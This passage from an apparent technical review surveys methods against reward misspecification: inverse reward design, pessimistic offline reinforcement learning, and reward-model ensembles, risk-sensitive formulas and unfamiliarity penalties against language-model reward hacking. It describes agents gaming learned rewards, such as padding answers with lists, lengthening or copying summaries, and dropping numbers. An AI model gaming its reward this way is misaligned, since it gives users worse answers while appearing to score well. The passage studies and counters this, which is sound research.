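where φ̃ is the average list of features the robot collects in the training environment if it follows the written reward, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. The training maps had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays uncertain about it.

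A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose that crossing one lava tile saves 2 points of travel, and that the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 for lava equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses to gain 2 points. A robot that plans for the worst of the three weights scores the crossing at −8 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises expected reward plans as if the average reward were the true one, however uncertain it is. They did not test an expected-value agent that had inferred the same rewards as their worst-case agent.

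Their experiment compared a robot that took the written reward literally with one that inferred possible rewards and planned for the worst case among a sample of them. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple versions, the robot could recognise each terrain. In the harder versions, it saw only 50 numbers for each tile, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain.

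The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and did about as well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as dirt, grass or target, the literal robot because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on these labels, which was harder because the labels are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. The outcome measured was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, so the experiment tested avoidance of a severe failure and not just average performance. It did not include a robot with an uncertainty penalty.

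They also compared two ways of taking the minimum. The robot could find the worst sampled reward for a whole path, or find it separately for each tile. Suppose a path crosses one tile of lava and one of ice, and the robot has sampled two rewards. The first gives lava −10 and ice 10, and the second gives lava 10 and ice −10. The path scores 0 under both rewards, so the first method does not penalize it. The second method takes −10 for each tile and scores the path at −20. Taking the minimum for each tile was substantially more robust in their tests, because a small sample may not contain a single reward that gives every unfamiliar terrain a low score.

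A minimum over rewards also depends on where each reward's zero point is set. If the designers describe one of two actions with features that are all zero, that action scores 0 under every candidate reward, and the robot chooses it unless the other action is better under all of them. The best solution tested was to measure each reward relative to its value for the average features of the training environment. An uncertain robot then behaves roughly as it did in training.

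This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) says the original method aims to choose actions whose possible rewards have low variance, and presents using the minimum reward as one way to do that. But the two approaches can lead to different choices. If a pot of gold is worth between 5 and 100, its possible rewards have a high variance and a minimum of 5, so a robot using a worst-case rule would choose it over a sure 4, while a robot with a heavy penalty on variance would not.

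### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and pessimism corrects for this.

Suppose the agent has an estimate r̂(a) of each action's reward r(a), and a bound u(a) on the error in either direction. It picks the action â for which r̂(a) − u(a) is highest. For any other action a,

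r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − u(â) ≥ r̂(a) − u(a) ≥ r(a) − 2u(a).

The agent therefore does at most 2u(a) worse than a. If the data cover one good action well, u is small for that action and the agent does almost as well, even if the data barely cover the others. An agent without the penalty could lose up to u(a) + u(â), and u(â) may be huge if it chose â because of a few lucky records. In problems with many steps, the errors add up along the states that the good policy visits, so the data need to cover only one good policy.

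In this simple case, the penalty is also a worst-case rule, since r̂(a) − u(a) is the lowest reward that the error bound allows.

The guarantee depends on a valid error bound, which is hard to get when disasters are rare. Suppose the plant's records include 100 hot runs, all worth 10, and enough steady runs to establish that their value is 4. If each hot run has a 0.001 chance of a burst valve, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs include none. An error bound based on the spread of the recorded rewards would then be 0, and the software would run the reactor hot. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that uses the range of possible rewards instead of the recorded spread. If designers know this range is 1,010, the 95% bound for 100 runs is about 137, and the software runs the reactor steady. It would need about 52,000 hot runs without a burst before it ran the reactor hot.

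MOPO (2020) and RAMBO (2022) apply pessimism to a learned model of the world. MOPO trains several neural networks to predict what happens next, lets the agent practise inside these models, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward wherever the models predict a wide spread of outcomes. RAMBO trains the model adversarially, to lower the agent's value while still fitting the recorded data. Cohen later proposed a similar adversary for training cautious agents.

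MOPO penalizes uncertainty even when all the possible outcomes are equally good, whereas RAMBO's adversary gains nothing by changing a prediction that doesn't affect the agent's value. The RAMBO paper reports better results than earlier methods on standard offline benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure the average return of simulated robots, and the algorithms differ in more than their form of pessimism, so the result is weak evidence that a worst-case rule prevents more disasters than a penalty does.

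Recent papers on language models cite this work as the source of their methods. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) lists MOPO among the precedents for its uncertainty penalty.

### Five reward models for every answer

Too much training on a learned reward can lower a language model's true performance, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could prevent this if the models make different mistakes, because when one scores an answer too highly, the others may not.

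Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third takes

mean − λ · variance,

where the variance measures how much the models disagree about the answer. The table applies the three rules to made-up scores from five models, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
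| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, −4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Suppose four models have missed a serious fault in answer A. The mean still ranks A above B, while the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, rank B higher. Every model scores C above B, and the minimum also ranks C above B, but the variance penalty ranks C second to last because one model scores it much higher than the others do.

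The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. The researchers labelled pairs of answers with it and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In the main tests they flipped 25% of the labels, because people who judge answers typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data from different random seeds.

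Some tests used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With n as high as 12,500 and noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models (the figure in the paper's abstract is 70%). Selecting answers by the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum score or a variance penalty did not.

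The other tests used reinforcement learning with PPO. The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as heavy to do the same, and it lowered performance significantly, so the combination worked better.

Neither cautious rule clearly beat the other. These are the shares of comparisons that each ensemble won against single reward models, with noisy labels:

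| Test | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PPO, 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

The standard deviations are about 1 point in the first row and 3 to 4 points in the second, so the gaps between the two cautious rules are not meaningful. The minimum is easier to use because designers don't need to choose a weight, although most reasonable weights worked well for the variance penalty.

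During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the agent maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty. The agent that maximised the mean was moving towards answers that some models overrated.

All these results concern average quality. The best-of-n tests used 1,000 prompts, so a severe failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of being missed. An average can also hide errors that are visible in a few sample answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, an agent trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length. The agents with cautious rules gave shorter, more readable answers, but the one trained on the minimum put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put the same airport at 70 miles.

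### Mistakes that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on preferences from real people and were less optimistic. Many reward models start from the same pretrained language model, so they may share errors that come from it. To measure this effect, the researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each one.

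For each model size and task, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more once a language model had been optimised against one of them. For summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

This diversity made ensembles more useful. In a best-of-n test on summaries with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat the original model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

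Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum "inferior to the alternatives" overall, while the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The more cautious rules, including one that subtracted the standard deviation from the mean, did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries. The choice of rule generally mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble.

Taking a minimum also brought back the problem of the zero point. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only which of two answers is better, so one model's rewards for every answer to a prompt could all be 5 higher without changing its ranking. That model would then almost never supply the minimum, and its ranking would have little effect on the result. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by training each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in every pair close to zero.

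No way of combining scores can correct an error that all the models share. If all five models give a bad answer a 6, the mean and the minimum are both 6 and the variance is 0. The researchers found several such errors by hand:

- The dialogue agent learned to write lists. About half its answers contained one, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
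- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

The members of an ensemble disagree most about answers near the boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and an agent that maximises their combined reward will move towards those regions. This is a serious weakness in ensembles as a safeguard against disasters, which tend to be rare or absent in training data. However, the five kinds of reward hacking were common faults, and the study didn't measure rare severe failures.

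Other researchers have tried to make ensembles use fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each reward model. It favors taking the minimum of the models' rewards over taking the mean or subtracting a measure of uncertainty, so researchers disagree about which rule is best. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison which found that ensembles that also adapt the network's inner layers resist reward hacking better than ones that differ only in the final layer. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence about diversity.

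*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) avoids ensembles by estimating the uncertainty of a single reward model and training the agent against an adversary. Eisenstein and colleagues object that an uncertainty set calculated this way covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons, not the features that a differently pretrained model would have learned to detect.

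### One formula for the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from a single expression, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They apply Hansen and Sargent's formula to an answer's possible rewards, which an adversary can now make less favourable. The answer's score is

−b · ln E[exp(−r/b)],

where b is again the price per nat of KL divergence and, for an ensemble, E is the average over its members. The score approaches the mean as b grows and the minimum as b approaches 0.

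The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

mean − variance/(2b) + further terms.

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the further terms are all 0 and the variance penalty is exact, with λ = 1/(2b). For other distributions it is an approximation, which can be very poor when b is small. Answer A, with four scores of 6 and one of −4, shows the difference:

| b | Exact score of A | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
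|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −4.00 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −12.00 |

Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a score of −12, because it is lower than any member of the ensemble gave. The same problem put C below B in the earlier table. The exact formula never scores an answer below the lowest score any member gave it, so it would always rank C above B.

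They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the further terms of the series. Even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71% at that size.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting b equal to the weight of the usual KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. That default seems doubtful given the results of Coste and colleagues, whose KL weight of 0.01 would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked well for them. At the same setting, the exact formula would instead amount to the minimum rule, because with K models it can exceed the minimum by at most b · ln K, or about 0.016 for five models. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights could differ by some factor, and that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated reward models. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does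 not test which rule works better or measure any kind of failure.

The derivation also has an optimistic version. If the agent treats reward as evidence of success and averages over its uncertainty instead of facing an adversary, the score becomes b · ln E[exp(r/b)]. With b equal to 1, answer A scores about 5.8, above its mean of 4. The same uncertainty can therefore make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on the decision rule. An agent that takes the mean ignores that uncertainty, like the robot that walks into the lava.

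### Choosing among fewer answers

Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises a reward that may be wrong, without estimating the uncertainty of each answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the 5% of answers with the highest proxy rewards exploit faults in the reward model and are worth 0, while every other answer is worth its quantile on the proxy reward. The average true value of the selected answer is then

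n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.45 for a single answer, rises to 0.62 for the best of four, and falls below 0.01 for the best of 100. Khalaf and colleagues analyse this pattern and propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the setting with the highest true reward. They also use a softer rule that usually picks high-scoring answers but sometimes picks others.

HedgeTune needs examples with known true rewards, which designers may lack for the failures that worry them most. It also maximises the average true reward. If one answer in a million causes a disaster, a modest set of examples won't include it, so the choice of n will not reflect that risk. The study's theory does not compare a minimum over reward models with an uncertainty penalty.

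### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The models in an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer far from their training data, so two recent methods measure how unfamiliar an answer is instead of how much several models disagree about it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each answer into internal features that predict people's preferences and keep little other information. They found, across four language models and 15 datasets, that the features of answers that exploited the reward were far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They therefore penalise answers in proportion to this distance.

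Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 3, but as 30 where the standard deviation is 0.1. They consider the usual KL penalty too restrictive because it acts on the probability of each token. Their penalty lets the agent change its wording freely as long as the features stay close to normal.

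In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new reward model gave consistently better results than a standard reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the feature space, so this study can't show whether a worst-case rule or a penalty works better. The comparisons measure average quality. The researchers also report the share of answers so far from normal that they would be expected less than 1% of the time. This share could warn developers that reward hacking has begun, but it doesn't measure how much harm the unusual answers do.

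Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea to best-of-n selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a measure of uncertainty. The selected answer is the one with the highest value of

reward − λ · prediction error.

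Yu and colleagues subtract this kind of error from the reward and call the result caution, whereas earlier researchers added it as a bonus to make agents curious about new situations.

They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each problem, and trained the small network only on Llama's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics from MATH-500, and on the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

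| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone fell as the number of answers grew, and the penalty prevented most of that fall. The paper says that accuracy with the combined method keeps rising with more answers, but its table shows a small fall from the peak.

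On the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. A penalty can only limit the damage from a bad reward model, and when the reward is bad enough, staying close to ordinary behaviour works better than optimising at all. Similarly, Carey's imitators beat the quantilizers in two of three games.

When the small network predicted the features of a random network instead of those of the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the main method. A more elaborate network predicted the features more accurately but was slightly worse at selecting answers. Yu and colleagues think it had also become too good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers, which made its error a less reliable sign that an answer was unfamiliar.

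Some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in the right format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, and typical answers follow it, so a rule that favors familiar answers will favor correctly formatted ones, whether or not it detects faulty reasoning. In one example, the reward model gave a very high rank to a long answer that was wrong and didn't follow the format, and caution moved it almost to the bottom. A correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place out of 1,000 to first.

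In the main experiments, this penalty beats an uncorrected reward model, but it is not compared with a worst-case rule that takes the minimum over several reward models. The experiments also measure average accuracy on problems with a right answer. Yu and colleagues expect similar results on safety tasks, but that depends on whether dangerous actions look unfamiliar. If the plant's training records contained many hot runs and no burst valves, another hot run would look familiar, and the penalty on it would be close to zero.
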